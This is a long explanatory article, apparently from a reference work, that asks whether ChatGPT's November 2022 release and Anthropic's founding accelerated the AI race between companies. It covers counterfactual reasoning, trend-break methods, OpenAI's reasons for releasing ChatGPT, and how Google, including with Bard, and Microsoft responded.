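# Did ChatGPT's Launch and Anthropic's Founding Speed Up the AI Race?

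## What does it mean to say that a decision sped up the AI race?

The AI race is the competition between companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which a company moves faster or takes less care because it expects a rival to move first. Critics of the race often trace it to two decisions. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded a competitor, Anthropic, and on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

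Both companies build large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and can then answer questions, write essays or produce software. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It became known in this field for GPT-3, a model it announced in 2020 and offered mainly to programmers, who built it into their own products. Google then had two AI laboratories, Google Brain, which it had started itself, and DeepMind, a London firm it had bought in 2014. It merged them in 2023 as Google DeepMind. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses. "Frontier AI" is the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the few companies that build them.

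ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3. OpenAI added a free chat page and some further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017, at first under Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. He tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Anthropic opened its own model, Claude, to the public in March 2023. The company defends its place at the frontier by appealing to a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices.

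### Five kinds of speeding up

People who disagree about whether these decisions sped up the race often mean different things by "sped up." They may mean earlier product launches, more spending, more competitors, faster technical progress, or less time spent on safety. Any of these can change without the others changing.

A company can launch a product earlier without the underlying technology advancing any faster. In early 2023, Christiano thought this was largely the case with ChatGPT. He attributed the attention it received to its talking directly with ordinary users, being easy for anyone to try, and reaching a public that had not noticed how good the models already were. He had a stake in this explanation because he was defending his own work on RLHF against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. One commenter who disagreed had run small Turing tests on an older OpenAI model with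 poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

Spending is easier to quantify, but the figure depends on what counts as AI investment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted, guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he took total AI investment to be $200–500 billion a year, including the internal budgets of Google and Microsoft, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. Much of their disagreement had been about the size of the total. Both men were guessing, and another participant thought the totals were inflated. Christiano also suggested that it would be better to ask how much spending ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long.

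An extra dollar does not always buy the same amount of technical progress. Habryka roughly guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens advanced AI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed directly at it. Progress can also speed up without any launches, inside laboratories that publish nothing.

The number of competitors is a separate matter. When staff leave one laboratory to found another, the number of companies rises by one but the number of researchers stays the same, at least at first. Habryka worried more about the number of competitors than about timelines. He expected Microsoft and Google to be less careful than the existing laboratories, and thought a world in which both were "doubling down" would be harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that very large companies often welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more.

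If a company brings a launch forward by three months, it has to take that time from training, product design or testing for dangerous behaviour, and only cutting the testing directly reduces safety. A company can also cut testing without changing its launch date. So a hurried launch, such as those that followed Google's "code red" (the reported name for its internal emergency response to ChatGPT), is weak evidence about safety unless we know what the company skipped.

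The five can even work against each other over time. An overhang is unused room for rapid progress, which builds up while something holds capabilities or spending below what is possible. Christiano argued that slowing AI down in the early years creates an overhang, because people underestimate the systems for longer and spending starts from a lower base, so later growth is steeper. He would rather see the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because he expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. He thought this cancelled most, but not all, of the benefit of delay. The argument depends heavily on his view of when safety work is most useful, and readers who place a high value on early theoretical work will find it less persuasive.

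### What would have happened otherwise

All five meanings involve comparing the real world with one that nobody can observe. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one decision had been different and the rest of the situation had been the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. If she had not cracked the egg, she would not have eaten it, so her eating it depends on her cracking it. The imagined world normally has the same past as the real one up to the decision, and events follow from there.

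Often, if one person or company hadn't done something, another would have done it soon after. Replaceability is the degree to which this is true. For example, suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients, so her true effect is smaller than 100 lives. This example appears in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), in which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours took back part of its earlier advice. Its readers had been treating the smaller effect as close to zero. Usually nobody knows how much smaller the effect is, and a large harm can still be large after it is halved. The surgeon's employer might have found no substitute, or a worse one. Similarly, a substitute for ChatGPT might have come a year later, worked less well,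 or come from a company with different habits.

Replaceability also changes how much people blame each other. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a village that needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build each ship. Across three experiments, participants held a helper more responsible the harder it would have been to find a replacement, so one of the village's two tailors got more credit than one of its four carpenters. The paper also cites earlier research on people who excuse immoral conduct by thinking "if I don't do it, someone else will". AI executives have an incentive to say the same. They may be right, but this is a factual claim about their rivals and needs evidence.

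An outcome is overdetermined when several independent causes each would have been enough to produce it, as when several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and any one of the shots would have killed him. Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, in which one assassin fires and her partner, who would otherwise have fired, sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. Her shot killed the man, even though he would have died without it. Similarly, "OpenAI set off the AI race" and "the race would have come anyway" can both be true. The remaining question is how much later the race would have started without OpenAI.

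### A few months once, or a faster pace

If a rival would have taken the same step three months later, the decision produced a pull-forward, meaning that something happens earlier but the later rate of progress does not change. A faster rate of progress, by contrast, saves more time the further away a milestone is. Suppose a milestone is 120 months away at the old rate. A three-month pull-forward brings it to month 117. A 10% faster rate brings it to month 109 (120 divided by 1.1), a gain of about eleven months. The table gives the months gained for milestones at different distances.

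| Milestone due at the old pace | Three-month pull-forward | 10% faster for good | 10% faster for one year only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 33 months | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 3 | 10.9 | 1.2 |

The pull-forward has the larger effect on anything less than 33 months away. Beyond that, the faster pace has the larger effect, and the difference keeps growing. In the last column, a burst of extra effort dies down after a year and leaves a small fixed gain, so it ends up as a pull-forward. A pull-forward can also shrink. If the early step only used up an overhang that rivals would have used a little later, progress is then slower for a while than it would have been, and some or all of the gain is lost.

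### Three tests

We can't observe what would have happened without the decision, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes what the people involved wrote and said about their reasons, how close other companies were to taking the same step, and whether measured trends changed when we would expect if the decision had an effect.

Documents and testimony can show which options a company considered and what it believed about its rivals. Even false beliefs matter, since a company that wrongly expects a rival to launch will still hurry. But such records often don't settle what a company's motives were. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) describes several years of research by Lebow and Janice Gross Stein on Cold War crises. They searched archives in four countries and interviewed former policymakers, but still had no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's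 and Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev had told various officials whatever they wanted to hear. A chief executive who speaks to investors, staff and regulators is similarly tempted to tell each group what it wants to hear.

People who know how events turned out rate that outcome as more likely than they would have beforehand, so anyone asked today whether the AI race was inevitable will lean towards yes. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent ending became impossible. Logically, the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when they considered the violent endings. An email from November 2022 is therefore better evidence than an interview from 2025, and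 a statement against the speaker's interest is better than either. But even a perfect record of why OpenAI acted would not show what Google would have done otherwise.

To judge whether a decision sped up the race, one has to look at rivals who were close to doing the same thing. This idea comes from the sociology of science. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) pointed to thousands of cases of scientists making similar discoveries independently. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Citation data in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) support Merton's view that breakthroughs tend to arrive in multiples, but also show that the multiples are not independent.

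That qualification matters a lot here. Habryka argued that nobody outside OpenAI had built a comparable RLHF system in the year and a half or so before ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff were the same people. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good without the earlier RLHF work. That may be true, but Schulman was a colleague at the same company, and a near-rival is good evidence only to the extent that it got there on its own. The rival must also have been willing to release its system. Merton's scientists wanted to publish, but a company can have a working chatbot and decide not to release it.

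The remaining test looks for a break in a trend. Medical researchers have worked out the method in detail, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the basic equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the thing measured. T is time, counted here from the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is a jump in level at the event, and β₃ is a change of slope. If the old trend was steady, a pull-forward appears as a jump with no change of slope, and a faster pace appears as a change of slope. For something that grows by a percentage each year, such as spending, Y should be its logarithm. The worked example is Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. In 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute coronary events dropped by 11% relative to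 the earlier trend.

Such changes are much harder to detect in AI data. If spending doubles every year, a three-month pull-forward lifts it 19% above the old trend at once, while growth at a 10% faster pace lifts it only 7% above after a full year, a difference that random variation could easily hide. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding in advance what sort of break to expect, because an analyst who chooses after seeing the data will mistake random variation for an effect. They also warn about other events around the same date. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, so a jump in spending that year could be due to either release. Researchers usually address this problem with a control, a similar series that the event did not affect, and *Are We in Control?*, a simulation study of these designs, notes that researchers commonly judge controlled versions more robust.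 A control is difficult to find here because it is hard to think of a frontier company that ChatGPT did not affect. Spending in a neighbouring industry could at least help to separate out the effects of interest rates and the general state of the economy.

The method suits outcomes that respond quickly, so it should work better for product launches than for technical progress, which may come years after the investment.

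### Rules for a sound what-if

Historians have long suspected that people use counterfactuals to confirm what they already believe. The political scientist Levy (2015) sets out rules meant to prevent this in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, building on earlier work by Tetlock and Aaron Belkin.

The best-known rule for choosing a what-if is the minimal rewrite, which means changing as little of the real world as possible, and preferably something that nearly went the other way. Al Gore winning the 2000 US presidential election requires changing only a few ballots in Florida, while a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 requires changing decades of earlier history. By this standard, "OpenAI holds ChatGPT back for a few months" is a good what-if and "OpenAI never exists" is a poor one, since removing the company in 2015 changes too much that came after. One also has to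 state exactly what changes. "No Anthropic" could mean that its founders stay at OpenAI, that they leave and start a research group with no products, or that they quit the field, and the answer may differ for each.

The rest of the imagined world must then be consistent with the known facts and with itself, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel violated it when he estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads. He assumed that other technologies, including cars, would have filled the gap, but Jon Elster pointed out that anyone able to build cars could have built railroads. Similarly, a world without Anthropic still contains its founders' skills and its investors' money, so a description of that world has to include what the founders and investors would have done with them.

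Counterfactual claims also become less certain with each step they add. One such claim might be that ChatGPT alarmed Google, Google then spent more, the money sped up research, and the hurry cut into safety testing. If each step is 80% likely given the one before, the chance that all four happened is only about 41%.

Finally, we have to ask whether the same outcome would have happened anyway. In 1965 a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku helped trigger the US escalation in Vietnam. Former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy later compared such incidents to streetcars, because if you miss one, another soon comes along. People who foresee a change can also bring about the same outcome by acting before it happens. Lebow thinks that without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 there would probably have been no world war, because by 1917 the growth of Russian power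 would have forced Germany into a defensive posture. Levy replies that German leaders could see this coming too, and would have had even more reason to fight before it did. Lebow and Levy know the same history and largely share a method, but they disagree about what the other players would have done with the extra time.

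## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT in November 2022?

Kevin Roose's New York Times column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) gives an early account of the release, based on three people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. They told him that GPT-4 was nearly ready in the autumn of 2022, after months of testing, and that OpenAI planned to launch it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let the public try it. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks, using an older model. The chatbot's working name was "Chat with GPT-3.5", after an improved version of GPT-3. The order confused some employees, who had been working towards GPT-4 all year. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the order.

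The journalist Karen Hao has described the same weeks twice, first with Charlie Warzel in the Atlantic article *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (November 2023) and then in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Reuters covered them again in June 2026. All three accounts say that OpenAI suddenly changed its plans in November 2022, partly out of fear of a rival.

### A chatbot on the shelf

OpenAI could set a two-week deadline because most of the work was already done. In December 2021 OpenAI produced WebGPT, a model that searched the internet and wrote answers, and the team then began connecting a similar conversational interface to GPT-3.5. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article, dates the start of work on the chatbot itself to early 2022. The team wanted a better way to train language models, and conversations give constant feedback on whether the model has done what the user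 wanted.

The first outside testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions but struggled, partly because it lacked the right data. Meanwhile, some employees were working on a "super-assistant" and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface, according to Reuters' 2026 report, carried by Daily Sabah. At one point OpenAI considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

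So by November OpenAI had a working chatbot and a vague intention to release something like it, but no urgent reason to do so before the new year.

### The rumour about Anthropic

Roose's sources told him that some executives feared "rival companies" would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. Roose didn't name the rivals, but Hao and Warzel reported that rumours were going round OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. In *Empire of AI*, Hao adds that people at OpenAI expected Anthropic to release it soon. Four people told Reuters, in a report that BNN Bloomberg published as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded at once by ordering staff to fast-track a competing product. One remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

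The agreement between three news organisations may be weaker confirmation than it appears, because nearly all the sources are anonymous and the same few people may have talked to more than one reporter. Sources may also have come to remember the story as more definite than it was. Roose's sources spoke within about ten weeks of the launch and, at least in the published article, worried about rivals in general. Those who spoke to Reuters were looking back after three and a half years, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to be first on the stock market and an article about their feud needed an account of how it began. However, Hao and Warzel had already named Anthropic in 2023. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Hendrix's interview with Hao, *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023). The rumour very probably did trigger the order, but it is less certain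 that it was the only rumour or that Anthropic was the only company the executives had in mind.

The rumour was also only half true. Anthropic did have a chatbot. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that the company trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and had a working model by that summer, but held it back partly for fear of setting off a race. But according to Hao, Anthropic had no imminent release planned. If she is right, OpenAI's executives acted on a mistaken belief that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot.

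Anthropic's later behaviour fits Hao's version. It opened Claude to the public only in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. A company about to launch in November would probably have moved faster. Still, Anthropic benefits from being known as the company that waited, and outsiders can't easily verify that it had no such plan.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

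In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. Its announcement on 30 November presented ChatGPT as a research release meant to gather users' feedback, and as the latest step in "iterative deployment", the company's policy of releasing AI gradually so that it can learn from real use and the public has time to adjust. Internally, according to Roose's sources, executives also hoped that feedback on the old model would help improve the new one.

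These reasons may well have been sincere, but they don't explain the timing. Feedback would have been just as useful a few months earlier, and OpenAI hadn't hurried then. Gradual release also didn't seem to require a weaker chatbot first, since until mid-November OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 and its chatbots together. The rumour explains the two-week deadline much better.

Brockman's explanation to Kahn has a similar gap. He described the release as almost a "Hail Mary" after the testers were indifferent and the expert bots failed. That explains why OpenAI had a finished chatbot it wasn't using, but not why it released the chatbot that November.

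Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave CNBC a different account in December 2023. He said the executive team spent an entire meeting some weeks before the launch debating whether to release ChatGPT at all. OpenAI had a limited supply of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Some at the meeting doubted that a chatbot was the right thing to do or worth their time. Altman was in favour of "just trying it". Lightcap's "weeks before" could refer to the mid-November decision or to an earlier meeting. If it was earlier, the executives were already debating a public release when the rumour arrived, and the rumour ended the debate.

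OpenAI may also have launched ChatGPT to help it raise money. It was raising capital at the time, and in January 2023 it announced a new investment from Microsoft of up to $10 billion. It needed the money. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, before counting employee stock options. Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the fundraising with the launch date, but OpenAI told him the timing was coincidental. Unlike the feedback theory, the fundraising theory would explain why the launch came in late 2022. But it assumes that executives expected the launch to impress investors, and most of the evidence about their expectations suggests they did not.

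### What witnesses said in court

Several of the people involved testified in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the company had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose. The reported testimony on ChatGPT's release is mostly about who knew of it beforehand.

Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Zilis's answers on the stand often differed slightly from her deposition. But another former director, Helen Toner, supported her on the main point.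 Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to the trial notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field, and wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed.

The directors' ignorance of the launch could mean that the decision was hurried, that executives considered the launch too minor to mention, or that the chief executive didn't like telling his board things. The testimony isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Lopatto reported that Altman testified about ChatGPT's consequences, saying it became clear in 2023 that OpenAI would need far more computing power.

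Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the complete opposite, which is a reason for caution about any single explanation from him. If she is right, an employee who heard "Anthropic is about to launch" and one who heard "we need feedback" could both be reporting accurately what Altman told them. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't help determine why OpenAI released ChatGPT, since it concerned the company's duties as a charity.

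### What OpenAI expected to happen

Almost nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to attract much attention. An employee told Hao and Warzel that some of the employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that the company had set aside server capacity for about that many users. Brockman predicted a single Twitter thread with no more than 5,000 likes. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched.

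ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, ten times the highest bet for the whole first week. Sign-ups overwhelmed the servers, and engineers took computing power from other projects to keep it running. Altman said in January that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users by early February. The better-known figure of 100 million came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic. The programmer Simon Willison considers Roose's number much more reliable.

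The low expectations were reasonable at the time. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot a few months earlier, and it had flopped. Meta withdrew another model, Galactica, after three days. The technology inside ChatGPT also wasn't new. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 to software developers for months. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's makers, told the magazine that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022, and that the team trained it by a similar method with some conversational data added. Staff who used more advanced systems every day thought a chatbot built on old technology might seem boring. Brockman wrote a year later that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider.

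The betting pool and the server capacity are stronger evidence of OpenAI's surprise than executives' recollections, because they reflect what people did before they knew the outcome. OpenAI prepared for 100,000 users, and it would have prepared for more if it had expected millions. The recollections may be less reliable because critics accuse OpenAI of starting a race, which gives its executives a reason to say they didn't expect ChatGPT's success.

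OpenAI's executives hurried because they were afraid of being second, so they were already racing. But they thought they were racing only for a modest lead in chatbots until GPT-4 arrived. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they weighed the effect on Google's or Microsoft's plans and decided to accept it.

### Did a demonstration of Claude inspire ChatGPT?

In a forum discussion about whether Anthropic deserved credit for holding Claude back, one participant offered a bolder version of the Anthropic story. He suggested that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. His best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and found it very impressive. He was only about 30% confident in this, since there were many other possible explanations.

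The timing is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT originated as a response to Anthropic's work. OpenAI was connecting a chat interface to GPT-3.5 soon after WebGPT, and a team was building the chatbot in early 2022, around the time that Anthropic was training the first Claude. The researchers at the two companies had recently been colleagues and were working on similar ideas from a shared background, and neither group needed to see the other's work to think of a chatbot.

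It is more plausible that word of Claude persuaded executives to finish and release what they already had. Reuters' sources describe almost exactly that, but they refer to rumours in mid-November, and neither Reuters nor Roose reports that anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude in use. The 30% estimate seems too high for the claim about ChatGPT's development and too low for the claim that news about Anthropic hastened its release.

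### How much of the timing was an accident

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to its earlier plan and released its first public chatbot that day, its change of mind in November brought the chatbot forward by about three and a half months. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 might have arrived a little earlier if ChatGPT hadn't taken up staff and computing power, or later without the pressure that followed ChatGPT's success.

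The timing of ChatGPT's release, a few months ahead of plan, looks largely accidental. It depended on a rumour that reached executives in a particular fortnight and was apparently wrong about the detail that made it urgent. Without the rumour, only the date would have changed, because OpenAI already had a finished chatbot, a chief executive who liked to try things, and plans for a public chatbot early in 2023.

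OpenAI would therefore probably have launched ChatGPT later if Anthropic hadn't existed. Anthropic could have this effect just by building a chatbot, without releasing or advertising anything. OpenAI also knew the abilities of its former colleagues there, which presumably made the rumour easier to believe. OpenAI still chose to respond by releasing ChatGPT, as another participant in the forum discussion insisted.

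It is harder to say how much later the release would have been. The executives in Roose's account feared more than one rival, so a rumour about Google or Meta might have had the same effect a few weeks afterwards. Without Anthropic, much more than the rumour would have been different. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020. If he and his co-founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have been in the meeting where the executives argued about whether to release ChatGPT.

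## What did Google, Microsoft and other companies change after the launch?

In early November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a research executive at Google, told the Associated Press that Google would not yet let the public mass-produce AI content without controls. He didn't think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that", according to Fortune (2023). ChatGPT came out four weeks later, and Google's management declared a "code red" before the end of December.

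ChatGPT caused some of the changes that Google and its rivals made next, and it sped up some projects that were already under way. A few changes, including Microsoft's huge investment in OpenAI, were so far along by November that ChatGPT can't have been the main cause.

### Google's code red

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but only a few outsiders could use it. Employees later told Bloomberg that the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023, republished by Insurance Journal). Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and left Google in 2022 to start a rival company, gave a commercial explanation in the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), saying Google's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their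 existing revenue streams". Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advert.

Both explanations may be true. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google could no longer keep the technology from the public or protect its search business by holding LaMDA back.

Less than two weeks after the launch, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss the company's AI projects. At a staff meeting that month, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. According to a summary on Slashdot, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean replied that Google had similar technology but more to lose if something went wrong, because people have to trust its answers.

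Pichai was less cautious in practice. In December, Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported, based on a memo and an audio recording they had obtained, that he had "upended the work of numerous groups" in response to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products until its conference in May 2023. The memo and recording date from the weeks after the launch and concern ChatGPT specifically, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT caused this reorganisation.

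Pichai later denied issuing a code red. In a March 2023 podcast interview, he acknowledged that other people had "probably sent emails" using the phrase and confirmed that he was urging teams to move fast, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*.

The US Justice Department, which was suing Google over its dominance of search, argued that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for the Bing search engine became public, then immediately declared a code red, Fortune reported in October 2023. But Microsoft announced both in early 2023, after the Times had already reported the code red, so the announcements can't have caused it. The department also had a reason to credit Microsoft, since it wanted to show that Google does better work when a search rival threatens it.

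ChatGPT's launch also drew Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into the company's work after they had given up their daily roles in 2019. According to a Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald, in December 2022 they held several meetings with executives at Pichai's invitation, approved plans to add chatbot features to search and pitched their own ideas. The Times also saw slides showing that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023.

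ChatGPT does not deserve credit for all 20. The review council's list included a third version of an existing app for trying out prototypes, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and an application that displays shoes in 3D. Google is very unlikely to have thought of all these in the two weeks after the launch. ChatGPT probably hastened some of them, but the planned demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features looks much more like a direct response to OpenAI. The 12,000 job cuts that Google's parent company announced in January had other causes too, mainly a hiring spree during the pandemic and fears about the economy.

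Three years later the positions had reversed. In December 2025, as Google's progress worried its competitors, Sam Altman issued his own "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025).

### Bard and the safety reviews

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bard was a lightweight version of Google's language model LaMDA, so the company already had the technology and only had to change its mind about releasing it. ChatGPT at least sped up that decision, though Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, later said the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway.

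Employees told Bloomberg that Google relaxed its safety reviews before launching Bard. In December, they said, Google's leaders became willing to take more risk and decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent" might be enough for a launch.

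Google staff who tested Bard criticized it. One found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled them. Gennai didn't dispute that her reviewers had objected, but said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with better guardrails and disclaimers.

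The slides the Times saw in January fit this account. Google had set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". It also planned to let teams developing AI carry out some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Accuracy and safety were priorities for the search demonstration. Google's aims for other products were less strict, and it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output while accepting that it couldn't prevent all of it. Gizmodo, citing the Times' December report, noted that Google could release some early prototypes to about 500,000 users under lower safety standards, with a warning attached. Google was doing this even though its own analysis had found that its tools for spotting hateful, sexual, toxic or violent content performed worse than OpenAI's published figures in every category.

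Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority, and that Google still applied the review process set up in 2018. Some employees agreed with him. One called Google's list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard "reasonably clear and relatively robust", and some believed Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "positive changes" in the code red. Engineers had previously struggled to get access to the company's best models.

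Google's own slides support the main claim of the employees who talked to reporters about ethical lapses, that Google lowered its bar for releasing some products. Given the timing, ChatGPT is the obvious cause. Those employees were probably unhappier than their colleagues, though, and the low morale of Google's ethics staff also had older causes. Google had forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021.

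### Google's papers and laboratories

At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told Google's researchers that they would have to hold back their papers until Google had turned the work into products. His division had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. According to two people who knew about the meeting, he said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

OpenAI had been reading those papers for years, but ChatGPT's success changed how Google saw the downside of publishing. Google had already tightened the rules for language model researchers after the code red. Brian Kihoon Lee, a former Google researcher, compared the change to a move from peacetime, when a company benefits from the whole field's growth, to wartime, when it also has to care how fast its competitors are growing.

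The new policy did not clearly speed up the AI race. It may have helped Google turn research into products, but it also gave everyone else less research to build on. Some researchers left Google because of it and may have taken what they knew to competitors.

It is less clear why Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Pichai said the aim was to "accelerate our progress in AI", and he put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes the merger as part of an overhaul meant to launch products quickly. Google had kept the two laboratories apart for nine years, so the timing suggests that ChatGPT at least hastened the merger. But this evidence is weaker than the memo and recording about the reassigned staff, and Google had a good reason to merge the laboratories anyway, because keeping them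 separate split its researchers and computing power.

### What Geoffrey Hinton said

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 after ten years. He told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of AI until the previous year, careful not to release anything that might do harm. He said this changed when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and threatened Google's main business, and that the companies were now in a competition that might be impossible to stop. Dean replied that Google remained committed to a responsible approach.

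On the day the interview appeared, Hinton denied that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. This is compatible with the interview if he blamed the competition more than Google. He was a researcher and didn't run product launches, so he is a better witness to the mood at Google than to how it decided to release Bard. He also dated the change slightly late, since the code red came before the new Bing, although Bard only opened to the public afterwards.

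### Microsoft's investment and Bing

Microsoft announced its new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The companies had been working towards it for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was a response to ChatGPT. Fortune noted at the time that Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and invested again in 2021.

The earliest sign of the new deal is an April 2022 email from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which Musk's lawyers presented at the 2026 trial. Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to how IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers and then lost the lead to Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion more in OpenAI when he wrote the email. Digital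 Today, relaying a CNBC report, gives the same date for it.

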